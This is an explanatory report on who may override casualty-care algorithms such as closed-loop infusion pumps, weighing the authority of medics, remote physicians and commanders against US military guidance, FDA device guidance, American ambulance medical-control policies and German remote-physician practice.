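# Who may countermand a casualty-care algorithm: the medic, the remote physician or the commander

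## The people, the devices and the powers in dispute

Casualty-care algorithms are computer programs that assess wounded soldiers and either recommend treatment or deliver it through a machine such as an infusion pump or a ventilator. Armies are interested in them mainly for wars in which a wounded soldier may wait many hours for a surgeon. During that wait, several people make decisions about the same patient, and they can disagree with each other or with the algorithm's choice of treatment.

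Suppose a soldier with fragment wounds to the pelvis and head is in his unit's truck, three hours after the explosion. A pump measures his blood pressure and gives him fluid whenever the pressure falls below a set figure. The medic sees fresh blood coming through the dressing and wants the pump off, because a higher pressure can drive more blood out of a wound that nobody can compress. A physician on a satellite phone is more worried about the head and wants the pump to keep running with a higher target, because an injured brain tolerates low pressure badly. The commander needs the truck to collect more wounded and wants this casualty out of it within ten minutes. They must settle whose decision stands while the pump keeps infusing.

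Few written rules specify who may countermand a casualty-care algorithm. There are arrangements for people to share authority over a patient. In online medical control, for example, a physician directs an American ambulance crew in real time by radio, phone or video. Whether any of these arrangements fits the pump depends on what the people around the truck are already allowed to do and what kind of device the pump is.

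### What a medic may do

A medic is a non-physician who gives care at the scene: a combat medic in the US Army, a corpsman in the Navy, a paramedic in a civilian ambulance. The Army's entry course takes 664 hours over 16 weeks and three days, according to *Combat Medic Specialist Training*, a course description from the US military's Medical Education and Training Campus (METC). For the first six weeks, students follow the civilian curriculum for emergency medical technicians and sit the national certification test. The rest covers battlefield trauma, triage, evacuation and some primary care. The course ends with a field exercise that includes a 72-hour combat simulation and an introduction to prolonged casualty care. Medics typically get fuller training in prolonged care later in their careers, according to Joint Base San Antonio (JBSA), the Texas base that hosts the course. JBSA also describes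 a bridge programme meant to introduce new medics to this kind of care.

Medics work under delegated authority, meaning they may perform only the medical acts that a responsible physician or a regulation permits, even if they know how to do more. The 75th Ranger Regiment's *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) describes how this works in an elite infantry unit whose medics train well past the entry course. The regiment's standing orders are written instructions, which a physician approves in advance, that let a medic treat without calling. A Ranger medic may use them only after passing the regiment's assessment, and only if the supervising medical director has expressly granted a scope of practice. The granting authority can withdraw these privileges. For everything else in the regiment's protocols, the medic must first contact a medical director. The handbook allows a physician assistant to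 take that call, but all care is still given under a physician's licence, and the medic is never an independent provider.

### Why the wait brings in physicians and machines

In 2009 Robert Gates, then US Secretary of Defense, ordered the evacuation of wounded troops within 60 minutes of injury, the so-called golden hour. *Prolonged field care for traumatic extremity injuries* reports that average time to care fell by about 45 minutes and that hundreds of soldiers survived who might otherwise have died. The policy depended on control of the air, a fairly small theatre and surgical teams close to the fighting, none of which is guaranteed in a war against a comparable power. Major General E. Darrin Cox of the US Army's 18th Theater Medical Command told Military Times (2026) that getting a casualty to a medical facility in 60 minutes may not be possible in the Pacific, so his command is looking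 at how to bring advanced care to the casualty instead.

The US military calls care during this wait prolonged casualty care. *Prolonged Casualty Care Guidelines* (Remley, Loos and Riesberg, 2021) defines it as the need to care for patients over extended periods when evacuation or mission requirements exceed what is available. In the first hour, the medic has what fits in a rucksack. From one to four hours, the medic has what a truck holds, and after that may have a building. The checklist draws on the routine of an intensive care unit and includes naming a team leader, charting vital signs, writing a nursing plan, re-examining the patient at intervals, and making sure that the caregivers eat and sleep. Soldiers with no medical job may have to help, for example by taking and recording vital signs.

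One item on the checklist is a teleconsultation, in which a caregiver asks a remote expert for advice about a patient. In a randomized trial, *Telemedicine Improves Performance of a Two-Incision Lower Leg Fasciotomy by Combat Medics*, remote guidance helped medics perform an operation that relieves pressure in a swollen leg and is normally done by surgeons. The trial examined how well medics performed the operation, not who decides whether they should operate.

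Automation can take over some of the medic's work. Cox's list of uses for autonomous systems includes managing a patient's vital signs and monitoring one patient so that the medic can treat others. Remote advice ends with a lost link, the state in which the medic, device and remote physician can no longer exchange messages in time to affect care. A pump that needs no link keeps following its earlier instructions. John Quinn, who has volunteered as a medical worker in Ukraine, argues in Quinn, Elenberg and Elster (2026), *The Future of Combat Medicine*, that the most important innovations of the war there are "new distributions of risk, skill, and authority". He expects software to help even non-clinical responders decide whom to treat next.

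### Recommending and acting

An advisory system is software that recommends an action which a person must carry out. *Decision Support System Proposal for Medical Evacuations in Military Operations* outlines one. Sensors on selected soldiers send vital signs to a program, which proposes a triage category for each of the wounded based on how urgently they need care. The proposal appears on the screens of first responders, medical officers and evacuation teams, and of commanders if required. Some monitors make no recommendation. One type estimates compensatory reserve, the body's remaining capacity to make up for lost blood before blood pressure collapses. According to *Wearable Sensors Incorporating Compensatory Reserve Measurement for Advancing Physiological Monitoring*, the committee that writes the US military's trauma guidelines wants such technology to help medics better judge whether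 a casualty needs fluid and whether he has had enough, though the medic still makes that judgement and gives the fluid.

A closed-loop device measures the patient and adjusts treatment by itself to reach a set target. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. Its guidance document *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which has no legal force, describes their three parts: a sensor, a control algorithm, and an actuator that delivers the drug, fluid or energy. One of its examples is a system that changes the rate of fluid or drug infusion in response to measured blood pressure.

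To countermand is to cancel or change a decision that a device or another person has made or is carrying out. With an advisory system, this mostly means not acting on its recommendation. A rule such as "do nothing until the physician agrees" delays treatment that an advisory system recommends, but lets a closed-loop device continue treatment it is already giving. If the medic and the physician argue for ten minutes over a recommended transfusion, the casualty goes without blood for that time, but if they argue over a closed-loop pump, he keeps receiving whatever it is giving.

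Declining a recommendation also may not stop others from acting on it. A medic who distrusts the triage software can treat the wounded in a different order, but a commander looking at the same ranking may already have sent the vehicle for someone else. The commander will not know the medic disagrees unless somebody tells him.

To stop a pump, someone must be able to reach its control or connect to it remotely. "Stop" might mean that the pump holds its last rate, switches to manual control or ends the flow, and the person who presses the button needs to know which will happen. Manufacturers have to plan for a related case, which FDA calls the fallback mode, in which a device stops operating because it has detected a fault. Fluid that has already entered the bloodstream stays there, and the patient's blood pressure responds to any change only after a delay. If the infusion was keeping the pressure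 up, ending it may be more dangerous than continuing it.

FDA warns manufacturers that automation can shift users from an active role to a passive one. Users may then trust the machine without checking it (automation bias), watch it less closely, or lose track of the patient's condition. A medic with full authority to stop the pump may therefore be late to notice that it needs stopping.

### Separate powers over one device

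"Control" of a closed-loop device covers at least six powers. For the pump in the truck they look like this:

| Power | What it involves | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the target | Choosing the blood pressure at which the pump aims | One choice governs every later change of rate |
| Starting | Checking that the casualty is suitable and switching on automatic mode | Somebody at the scene must attach the sensor and the line |
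| Adjusting | Changing the flow from minute to minute | The algorithm normally does this, so a person must first take over |
| Stopping | Ending automatic mode, or ending the infusion | The device may also stop by itself after a fault |
| Restarting | Returning to automatic mode | The reason for the stop may still be there |
| Answering for the result | Accepting the professional, disciplinary or legal consequences | This may fall on someone who never touched the pump |

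Different people can hold different powers. In one unit, a physician might set the target by phone, while the medic starts the pump and the algorithm adjusts it. Anyone at the scene could stop the pump, but restarting it would require the physician's agreement. Another unit might let the medic set the target within limits that the medical director had fixed before the mission, with the physician only advising. A human is "in control" in both units, but the dispute in the truck would be resolved differently in each.

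Manufacturers partly decide who controls the device before any unit receives it. FDA recommends that they consider whether physicians, nurses, other clinical staff, patients or other caregivers will operate it, whether patients will be able to modify the target, and whether technicians can configure it. These are questions of safe design, and FDA does not rank the users. But if the software locks the target, nobody in the truck can change it, whatever their rank or licence.

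The powers also overlap. A physician who can change only the target can nearly stop the infusion by setting the target low enough. A commander who never touches the controls can disrupt the treatment by ordering the casualty out of the truck. FDA lists movement of the patient among the disturbances that can alter his response, and motion can also corrupt the sensor's readings.

Responsibility is the hardest of the six to assign. In the Ranger system, the person exercising medical control must state, in speech or in writing, that he or she assumes responsibility and liability. A physician can do that for an order given to a medic. It is less clear who does it when the pump changes its own rate, since the person who chose the target, the person who switched the pump on and the company that wrote the algorithm all contributed to the change.

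### On what grounds each person claims authority

The medic can see and touch the patient. FDA notes that a closed-loop device may rely on a single measured variable where accepted practice calls for a comprehensive assessment. In the truck, the pump has only a pressure reading, while the medic can also see the wet dressing, the colour of the skin and the breathing, and may find that the line has slipped out of the vein. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* gives such observations considerable weight. Ranger medics follow a fixed order of treatment that begins with massive bleeding, but they must keep asking what is killing the patient now and, if the cause is clear, act on it "regardless of the algorithm". "Algorithm" here means a memorised sequence, not software, so the passage is hard to read as permission to switch off a pump, but it does show how the regiment wants its medics to think when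 a procedure does not fit the patient.

A remote physician is a doctor who advises or directs care over a communication link. The physician claims authority from expertise and from a medical licence. The physician has years of training, compared with the medic's sixteen weeks. The licence matters because the medic's permission to treat derives from it. *2023 SMOG Digital* (2023), the US Army's guidelines for medical flight crews, states that federal regulations and most state laws on emergency services require a physician to direct advanced life support given before the patient reaches hospital.

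USCENTCOM's *Healthcare Operations* (2023), a regulation of the US command for the Middle East, lists a round-the-clock telephone service that deployed forces can use when their own medical chain of command lacks a skill. The specialist who answers may know more about head injuries than anybody in the unit but have no place in the chain through which the medic received permission to treat. Whether the specialist's answer is advice or an order is a question for military teleconsultation generally.

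The commander is responsible for the unit and its mission, and need not have medical training. The commander's claim to countermand the algorithm rests on the mission and on other lives, including those of soldiers who are not yet wounded. Military medical guidance accepts much of this claim. In the *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026), the US standard for treatment at the point of wounding, the first instruction for care under fire is to return fire and take cover. For mass casualties, Remley and colleagues put security first until the threat is contained, and they tell responders to scale medical action to "maximize lethality then survivability". The law limits what a commander may order about a patient's treatment, but an order about the truck is different. USCENTCOM distinguishes evacuation on medical vehicles from evacuation on non-medical ones, and a unit's own truck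 is non-medical and has other uses. Sending it away does not change the pump's settings, but it may remove the pump's power supply, and electrical problems are among those that Remley and colleagues want a medic to anticipate.

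## American ambulance crews and the physician on the radio

An American paramedic, much like the medic in the truck, treats patients with permission from a physician who is usually somewhere else. Ambulance services have had to decide what happens when that physician, the paramedic and others at the scene disagree, and many have put their decisions in writing. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), a professional body, approved its first statement on the subject in April 1984, according to the revision history in its *Out-of-Hospital Medical Direction and the Intervener Physician* (2016).

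### Authority borrowed from a medical director

The ambulance system's medical director, a physician who may never speak to a given crew during a call, gives paramedics this permission. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Qualifications, Responsibilities, and Authority of Individuals and Institutions* (2022), a standard for ambulance services, calls the arrangement delegated practice. The director writes the treatment protocols, sets the training that crews need, and can suspend a paramedic from patient care during a review. The director can also recommend that the certifying agency withdraw a paramedic's certificate, though ASTM requires every system to have an appeals procedure for that.

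The director exercises authority over paramedics through standing orders, which ASTM defines as "strictly defined written orders", and through online medical control. *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls* (Rai, Tennyson and Marshall, 2020) describes how Massachusetts divides the work between the two. Paramedics there treat patients under standing orders and can usually accept a refusal of care without calling anyone. They must call a physician when moving an unstable patient between hospitals, when ending resuscitation under the state protocol, or when a patient refuses further care after an invasive treatment, such as dextrose for low blood sugar.

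Crews used to have far less freedom. *Medical Control* (Rubin, 2016) collected the memories of paramedics with more than 30 years in the job. Sharon King, who qualified in Arkansas in 1986, recalled having no written protocols and doing whatever the doctor on the line wanted. Mark Mosier, who worked in Oregon and Washington, had to call before giving aspirin or nitroglycerin. He said standing orders later made him much more independent, but he was still glad to have a physician to call.

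ASTM gives control of the scene to the person present with the most appropriate training and knowledge in prehospital care. ACEP's *Out of Hospital Medical Direction and the Intervener Physician* takes the same position and adds that this person is typically a member of the ambulance crew, acting as the medical director's agent. A physician who stops at a road accident, such as a dermatologist, therefore has no automatic right to direct the paramedic. ACEP intends its statement to guide local protocols, not override them, so the detailed order of precedence is set locally.

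### Who outranks whom at the scene

San Francisco has just rewritten its rules. The February 2026 text of Policy 4041, San Francisco EMS Agency's *Physician On-Scene* (2026), is a committee draft with a blank effective date. A companion draft, Policy 4044, the agency's *Scene Management* (2026), covers conflicts between crews. The agency's advisory committee approved both unanimously on February 24, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The agency's subsequent *Advance Release for Training Purposes for EMS Policies and Protocols* (2026) lists October 1, 2026, as their scheduled effective date. The rules described here come from the February drafts, and the final wording may differ.

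Three other local documents are useful for comparison. SAEMS's *Healthcare Provider on Scene* (2023) is an Arizona protocol. UTSW/BioTel's *Physician Coordination at the Scene of a Medical Emergency* (2014 edition) covers the Dallas system run from the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center. Santa Cruz County EMS Agency's *On-Scene Medical Control* (2018) is mostly about paramedics who disagree with each other.

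The two Californian agencies differ on who takes charge when a second paramedic arrives. In Santa Cruz, the first paramedic to arrive stays in charge of the patient until he or she hands over. In San Francisco, the first crew treats the patient until the ambulance crew arrives, then stays to help. An off-duty nurse, or a doctor without a California licence, may make suggestions in San Francisco but may not take over.

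San Francisco's agency gives the patient's own doctor no special rank and counts a personal physician as one kind of physician on the scene. BioTel, by contrast, does not require a doctor who is already treating the patient in a clinic or hospital to show a licence or ride in the ambulance, and crews generally respect that doctor's choice of destination. If the doctor orders a drug or procedure, however, the paramedics explain that they can give only the care in BioTel's guidelines. A doctor who persists must speak to BioTel's physician.

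A bystander physician in San Francisco receives a card with three options: help the crew while it remains in charge, ask to speak to the physician at the base hospital (the hospital that directs crews by radio or phone), or take over completely. Monterey County EMS's *Physician on Scene* (2023) relies on a State of California card that also offers three options. A physician who takes over in San Francisco must accept total responsibility, sign for every instruction, and stay with the patient until a hospital doctor takes responsibility. SAEMS and BioTel impose similar duties and also require the online physician to agree before the crew follows the bystander. BioTel's note asks physicians who will not accept its terms to "stand back".

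The online physician therefore has the highest medical authority in all four places, but the route to that physician depends on who is arguing:

| Agency | Who disagrees | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco EMS Agency | A paramedic has concerns about a bystander physician's instructions | The paramedic calls the base hospital for guidance and files an exception report |
| San Francisco EMS Agency | Two paramedics, in a way that threatens the patient's safety | The worried paramedic calls the base-hospital physician, whose decision is final, informs the supervisors and files a report within 24 hours |
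| SAEMS | The crew and another healthcare provider at the scene | The crew puts that person in contact with the online physician |
| UTSW/BioTel | The crew and a physician it knows to be experienced in ambulance care | The crew calls BioTel at once and asks for a supervisor to come |
| UTSW/BioTel | The crew and a treating doctor, over transport or destination | The crew consults BioTel and asks for a supervisor to come |
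| Santa Cruz County EMS Agency | Two crews, with the patient close to death | The first paramedic stays in charge and rides to the closest hospital |
| Santa Cruz County EMS Agency | Two crews, with a stable patient | The crews may call the base hospital and must then follow its direction |
| Santa Cruz County EMS Agency | Two crews, when the base hospital is out of reach or could not help | The incident commander mediates and, if necessary, decides |

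The patient also needs treatment while the crew calls the physician. San Francisco EMS Agency's *Scene Management, Physician on Scene and Mass Gatherings* (2009), which the city is replacing, lets the "most conservative patient-based decision" prevail until the base-hospital physician rules. The February drafts contain no such rule for crews in dispute. BioTel allows a patient's personal physician to order the crew not to resuscitate, subject to several conditions that include approval by BioTel's physician. If there is any doubt about the order, the crew starts resuscitation and calls while it works. Santa Cruz forbids crews to delay care or transport while they argue about a suspected error.

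Santa Cruz is also the only one of the four to give a non-medical commander a say. The incident commander, usually a fire captain or battalion chief on a medical call, has "ultimate authority" there regardless of medical training. This includes authority to settle conflicts between paramedics, so a fire captain could end a stalemate over treatment. In nearby San Mateo County, the EMS Agency's *Authority at Scene* (2026) puts one authority in charge of the scene, its security and its resources, and another in charge of triage, treatment and transport. If the two conflict and the patient cannot wait, the base-hospital physician decides.

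These hierarchies work less well when more than one ambulance service is involved. The *2026 National EMS Medical Directors Course and Practicum Student Case Study Booklet* (2026), from the National Association of EMS Physicians (NAEMSP), includes a teaching case about a 67-year-old driver with chest injuries and very low blood pressure. An emergency physician who saw the crash helped a ground crew treat her, and a helicopter crew from another service then took over. The ground crew's supervisor arrived and insisted on the nearest trauma centre, 22 minutes away by road. The bystander physician wanted a higher-level centre, ten minutes away by air. The helicopter crew called its own online physician, who worked at the higher-level centre, and followed an order to fly there. The woman went into cardiac arrest on the way and died. The supervisor complained afterwards that she had been in his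 jurisdiction and that the destination was his decision.

NAEMSP uses the case to teach medical directors to settle in advance their policies on aircraft, destinations and physicians at the scene. A rule that the online physician has the last word would not have been enough here, because the helicopter crew's online physician had no evident authority over the ground crew's supervisor.

### Orders a paramedic must refuse, and orders that look harmful

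A paramedic's scope of practice is the set of medical acts that state law and local policy allow at that level of licence. San Francisco crews may not exceed it, under a rule in the San Francisco EMS Agency's *Prehospital Personnel Standards & Scope of Practice* (2026) that took effect on April 1, 2026. SAEMS bars paramedics from following a request from a physician at the scene if it falls outside their scope. In Dallas, a bystander who has BioTel's approval to direct care must still keep to what paramedics may do.

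A physician who wants an intervention beyond the crew's scope of practice has to perform it personally. Under the SAEMS rule for official teams of physicians who respond to emergencies, the physicians do not normally have to ride to hospital with the patient, but they must if they have performed an intervention beyond the scope of the highest-licensed crew member present.

A paramedic's scope of practice and standing orders are separate limits. A Massachusetts paramedic whose patient needs more than the standing orders cover can call a physician for an order. None of the policies from San Francisco, Arizona, Dallas or Santa Cruz allows a physician to widen a paramedic's scope of practice over the phone.

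An order can fall within a paramedic's scope of practice and still be dangerous, for instance because the dose is wrong for the patient. Paramedics can challenge such an order if it comes from a physician at the scene. In San Francisco, they call the base hospital whenever they have concerns. BioTel's crews may follow a physician they know to be experienced in ambulance care only if they agree that the direction is appropriate. When a bystander physician has taken over, BioTel's crews assist only within their scope and the standard of care, meaning what a competent practitioner would do, so they can refuse a treatment that is permitted but plainly bad.

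The policies from the same four places have no comparable step for a paramedic who believes that the online physician's order will harm the patient. The paramedic can question the order. HMP Global Learning Network's *NAEMSP* reports that speakers at an NAEMSP meeting advised crews to read every order back. This should catch a misheard dose, but it does not settle what to do when the physician has heard the objection and repeats the order. ASTM still makes all prehospital providers accountable for their actions, and Santa Cruz holds every paramedic and technician at the scene equally responsible for the patient's care.

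Mistaken orders are a realistic worry because the doctor on the line may know little about ambulance work. Receiving hospitals still provide most online direction, often with limited knowledge of local protocols, according to the description of *1, 2, 3...Not It!*, a 2025 course from the American Academy of Emergency Medicine. Matt Giacopelli, a Pennsylvania paramedic who also spent years assisting online physicians in another state, told Rubin that doctors occasionally order drugs the ambulance does not carry.

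### What the calls achieve

Rai and colleagues listened to recordings of all 519 calls that ambulance crews made during 2016 to a dedicated physician line at one Massachusetts academic centre. The physicians on the line specialised in emergency medical services and oversaw services that respond to more than 120,000 calls a year, so crews used the line in fewer than 1% of responses. That figure understates how often crews sought advice, because they could also radio the destination hospital and the study did not count those conversations.

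Crews called most often about patients who refused care, with 167 calls. Another 122 calls were requests for medication orders. In 64, the crew wanted help deciding what level of ambulance a transfer needed, and 41 concerned ventilator settings or sedation for patients on a ventilator. Twenty were requests to end resuscitation. The average call lasted about three minutes, and the calls took 26.6 hours of physician time in total over the year.

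Rai and colleagues expected the calls that paramedics still made after standing orders became widespread to be harder and therefore longer. Many did involve complex decisions, but the calls were on average slightly shorter than the four minutes found in earlier research. They suggest that physicians who specialize in ambulance care may answer more efficiently, but they could not test this without a comparison group of ordinary emergency physicians. The study was also descriptive, with a single researcher classifying the calls, and it did not report how often paramedics and physicians disagreed or whether the calls improved patients' outcomes.

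The only measure of effect concerns refusals. Physicians spoke directly to the patient in 48 of the 167 refusal calls, and five patients changed their minds. Kevin Pesce, who supervised medical control in Suffolk County, New York, gave Rubin a more favourable account. He said his department handled about 3,500 refusals a year and persuaded roughly 20% of those patients to go to hospital, where a third were admitted. That would be about 230 admissions a year, though the figures are his own estimates. Some refusals also raise a question of authority. In another of NAEMSP's teaching cases, a father refuses to let paramedics assess his two children after a scooter crash, saying he is a physician and has checked them himself. The crew asks the online physician for help because the father is both a parent withholding consent and a doctor giving a clinical opinion.

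Rai and colleagues also summarise older research on treatment orders, most of it from the 1980s and 1990s. Rottman and colleagues (1997) found that protocol-based care in an urban system did at least as well as care directed by an online physician. Rai and colleagues cite Erder and colleagues (1989) and Wuerz and colleagues (1995) for the four-minute average and for the finding that calls lengthen the crew's time at the scene and delay arrival at hospital. Erder and colleagues concluded that most patients would leave the scene sooner if paramedics could choose when to call. Rai and colleagues also describe an unnamed study in which crews gave 86% of treatments under standing orders and the overall paramedic error rate was 0.6%.

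This research supports letting paramedics give common treatments without asking a physician, but it is much weaker evidence about unusual patients. Average results can look the same under protocols and under physicians even if the physician makes a large difference in one case in several hundred. A medical director can also learn little from the 0.6% figure without knowing how serious the errors were.

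At the NAEMSP meeting, the emergency physicians John Gallagher and John Lyng cited a study in which crews left out important information in more than two-thirds of calls. In Texas data they also cited, poor reception accounted for 55% of failed calls, and an unanswered call or absent physician for another 35%.

### Whether routine calls should end

In 2002 Bryan Bledsoe, an emergency physician and former paramedic, published an editorial called "Adios, Rampart: Give Medical Control the Boot". Rampart was the fictional hospital whose doctors directed paramedics by radio in the 1970s television series *Emergency!*. According to Rubin, Bledsoe argued that "aggressive, medically sound standing orders" were cheaper and more efficient than real-time control, and that continuous review of cases would find and correct substandard treatment.

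The older research supports his argument about delay well. But the later review he proposes for catching errors cannot help a patient who has already received the wrong drug, even if it improves the protocol and leads to retraining for the paramedic. Medical directors may reasonably accept that limit where errors are rare and mild. The case for a second opinion beforehand is stronger when a treatment can kill in minutes, provided that calling the physician does not itself cause a dangerous delay.

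Physicians who want to keep the calls mostly defend them as a help in hard cases. Mohamud Daya, medical director of an Oregon fire and rescue service, told Rubin that nobody can write a protocol for every condition. His example was a sedative that lowers blood pressure. If the protocol permits it at a systolic pressure of 100 or more, a patient at 101 qualifies for the full dose, but a sensible paramedic would start with less. Jullette Saussy, a former medical director in New Orleans and Washington, wanted crews to be able to reach a physician at any hour. She knew most of her paramedics by voice and said she could tell from their tone how sick the patient was.

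Daya's example shows the value of good judgement more than of calling a physician, since an experienced paramedic could reduce the dose without help. Saussy's argument depends on a physician who knows the crews, and Lyng described a rural Minnesota service that lacks one. The service has one full-time and three part-time medics, is two hours from the nearest major centres, and often cares for a patient for six to eight hours. A travelling doctor at a small local hospital answers the medics' calls for one week a month, and nurse practitioners answer them for the other three. The crews who spend longest with their patients, and so most closely resemble military medics, may have the least specialised help available by radio.

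Gallagher and Lyng offered a way to identify routine calls. If the online physician always approves a particular request, the medical director can add that treatment to the standing orders. If the physician always refuses, the director can remove the option. Crews then call only when the answer depends on the patient.

In April 2026 San Francisco's emergency medical services agency reduced the number of trauma and poisoning situations in which crews must contact the base hospital, according to its *Policy & Protocol Update Summary* (2026). In February its committee had also voted to drop a required call 15 minutes after crews give droperidol, a sedative, to an agitated patient. The agency kept a role for the physician in some harder decisions. For example, if a patient in cardiac arrest still has a heart rhythm that might respond to a shock after 30 minutes of resuscitation, the crew must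 either transport the patient or call the base hospital.

### If the disputed order came from software

San Francisco's proposed rule on artificial intelligence covers only paperwork. San Francisco EMS Agency's *Documentation of Prehospital Care* (2026), a draft put out for public comment in July, would let crews use AI tools built into their patient-record software. Crews would have to check the text and disclose that they had used AI, and they would be responsible for the consequences of any AI error. The August agenda of the agency's advisory committee, in San Francisco Department of Emergency Management's *2025-2026 Protocol & Policy Suggestion Form* (2026), lists a tentative release date of April 1, 2027.

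None of the protocols and position statements above covers a treatment order from software. The rest of this section is therefore inference from rules written for people.

The program's authority would depend largely on whether the medical director had adopted it. An app that a paramedic downloaded privately could offer suggestions, as an off-duty nurse can, but the paramedic would remain in charge. It could not take over as a bystander physician can, because it has no licence and cannot accept responsibility for the patient.

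If the director wrote the program into the protocols, its recommendations would come closer to standing orders, and a paramedic who ignored one might have to justify departing from the director's instructions. ASTM's definition fits some programs better than others. "Give 250 millilitres of fluid if systolic pressure falls below 90" is a strictly defined order, whether a person or a pump carries it out. But if a program weighs dozens of measurements, the director cannot list its recommendations in advance, and would be approving a method of reaching orders without having seen the orders.

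Scope-of-practice rules raise a different difficulty, because they limit what a paramedic may do, and a closed-loop device can perform an act that the paramedic may not. Suppose only a physician may adjust a certain drug, and a pump adjusts it automatically. A regulator could treat switching on the pump as performing the adjustment, which would bar the paramedic from using the device, or as merely starting equipment that the medical director has approved. The protocols give no basis for choosing.

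A paramedic who disagreed with the software would presumably call the online physician, as in most other disputes. A closed-loop pump would keep infusing during the call, so somebody would have to specify beforehand what it does during a dispute. San Francisco's old preference for the most conservative decision would not help the casualty in the truck, whose two injuries call for opposite treatment.

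The same approach would give the medic less recourse if the physician had set the pump's target. The medic could ask the physician to overrule the algorithm's flow rate, but would have to take any objection to the target to the physician who set it.

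## Civilian systems that give the remote physician formal power

American medical directors let paramedics give many common drugs without calling a physician. Germany kept such drugs reserved for physicians much longer, so when ambulance services in and around Aachen connected their crews to a remote doctor in 2012, that doctor's order made the treatment legal. In American hospitals served by remote intensive care units, by contrast, the bedside doctors already have full authority over their patients and decide in advance how much of it the remote doctor may use.

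### What German paramedics could not do alone

In Germany an emergency physician travels to serious cases in a separate car and meets the ambulance there. *Implementation phase of a multicentre prehospital telemedicine system to support paramedics* (Bergrath, Czaplik et al., 2013) describes the 2012 rules. Paramedics who gave a drug or performed an invasive procedure also had to summon this physician, and even an intravenous line counted as an advanced measure. They could give an opioid only if a physician ordered it, and the physician could not issue a standing order for future patients.

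Germany's new paramedic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über den Beruf der Notfallsanitäterin und des Notfallsanitäters* (2013), came into force in January 2014. It lengthened full-time training from two years to three, but paramedics still could not treat most pain by themselves. Felzen, Beckers and colleagues (2019), in *Utilization, Safety, and Technical Performance of a Telemedicine System*, list four conditions for giving a drug without a physician's order. The situation had to be life-threatening, a written procedure had to fix the drug and dose, no less invasive measure could achieve the same effect, and an emergency physician had to be on the way already. A broken hip is very painful but seldom meets the first condition. Emergency physicians therefore drove out to treat pain, which made them unavailable to other patients in the meantime.

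The law required a physician to decide, but the physician did not have to be with the patient. A physician in a control centre could assess the patient over a link and order morphine, which the paramedic could then legally inject.

### What reaches the remote physician

The paramedics start the consultation by opening a voice connection through their headsets. The remote physician works through a checklist on a screen, first the airway, breathing and circulation, then symptoms, allergies, current medicines and medical history. Meanwhile, the physician can switch on a live feed of blood pressure, oxygen saturation and heart rhythm from the ambulance's monitor. The crew can add a 12-lead ECG and smartphone photographs. The physician orders drugs or procedures only after this assessment.

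The video camera in the 2012 system was fixed to the ambulance ceiling, so the physician had live video only once the crew had loaded the stretcher into the vehicle. While the patient was still in a flat or at the roadside, the physician worked from voices, numbers and still pictures. A portable box sent the data over three mobile networks at once, and a second unit in the vehicle could use up to five.

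It is not clear how much this equipment adds to a telephone call. *Decision Support Capabilities of Telemedicine in Emergency Prehospital Care* (Kim, Groombridge and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven studies of real emergencies. In one, consulting physicians rated the usefulness of ordinary phone calls at an average of 4 out of 5 (107 consultations), and that of calls with live data and video at an average of 3 (32 consultations). These ratings are the physicians' opinions and do not show which method led to better decisions, but they give some reason to think that a medic with only a voice link can still get useful help.

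### From the first month to routine service

Bergrath and colleagues put the system into five ambulances in four districts during August 2012. It ran on weekdays during working hours, and crews chose whether to call. They called in 35 of 296 emergency missions, and the calls averaged about 25 minutes. The remote physicians ordered 50 doses of 16 drugs in 21 of those missions, including opioids in five. They also chose the hospital in 13 missions.

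A 67-year-old woman in a rural area dislocated her shoulder falling from a ladder. The remote physician ordered five milligrams of morphine, which reduced her pain from 8 out of 10 to 3. The emergency physician sent out with the ambulance arrived 16 minutes after the consultation began and added a second opioid. In another case, an 83-year-old man's heart had stopped. The remote physician heard over the headset that the crew could not open his airway properly and suggested a different device, which worked. An inexperienced emergency physician then arrived, and the remote physician stayed on the line and recommended giving drugs through a needle into the bone because nobody could find a vein. Bergrath and colleagues mention no rule for when the two physicians disagree.

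The 35 consultations produced no reported medical complications or friction between crews and doctors, but they are too few to reveal rare harms. The information about friction came from telephone debriefings between the paramedics and the physician who had just directed them, so a paramedic who resented an order might well have kept quiet.

All but one of the technical failures were minor. Bluetooth interference sometimes made the headsets noisy. The serious failure occurred when a crew treating a moderate allergic reaction on the ground floor of an office building could not start a consultation because none of the three networks was stable. Bergrath and colleagues considered adding a satellite link in future, but thought it would not have worked in that building either.

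Aachen made the remote physician part of its regular service in 2014 and later extended coverage to 24 hours a day. Felzen and colleagues examined the 6,265 consultations from the first three years. The remote physicians ordered non-opioid drugs in 82% of them and opioids in 21%, and sent an emergency physician to the scene in about 4%. The link failed completely in 18 of the 5,220 consultations for which a physician filled in the technical questionnaire. Voice was the most reliable component and failed in 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.9% for live vital signs.

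Felzen and colleagues found six adverse events. In one, a patient received Bronchospasmin, which opens the airways, instead of Buscopan, which relieves cramps, because the two German brand names sound alike. The patient was not harmed. Felzen and colleagues argue that the same mix-up could have happened with a doctor in the room, which is true, although that doctor might also have noticed the wrong ampoule. Six is probably an undercount, because the researchers searched the remote physicians' own records for certain words and rescue drugs and so could not find complications that nobody had written down. They acknowledge that doctors may not have recorded common side effects.

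### How the law has moved authority back to the paramedic

Since March 4, 2021, section 2a of Germany's paramedic act has allowed paramedics to treat patients on their own responsibility, including with invasive measures. They must have learned and mastered the measure in training, and the patient must need it to avert death or serious lasting damage. The current text, amended in July 2023, expressly includes drugs. This permission lasts until an emergency physician arrives or other medical care begins, including remote care. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2021), the German parliament's research service, section 2a was the act's first mention of remote physicians. In its explanation of the bill, the government stressed that a physician must make the decision, at whatever distance.

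Once the remote physician takes over, the paramedic's independent authority ends. Martin zur Nieden, the physician of the national fire service association, teaches crews that a physician's decision takes precedence over treatment on the paramedic's own responsibility, even when the physician is remote (*Heilkundliche Maßnahmen durch Notfallsanitäter/innen im Rettungsdienst*, 2024).

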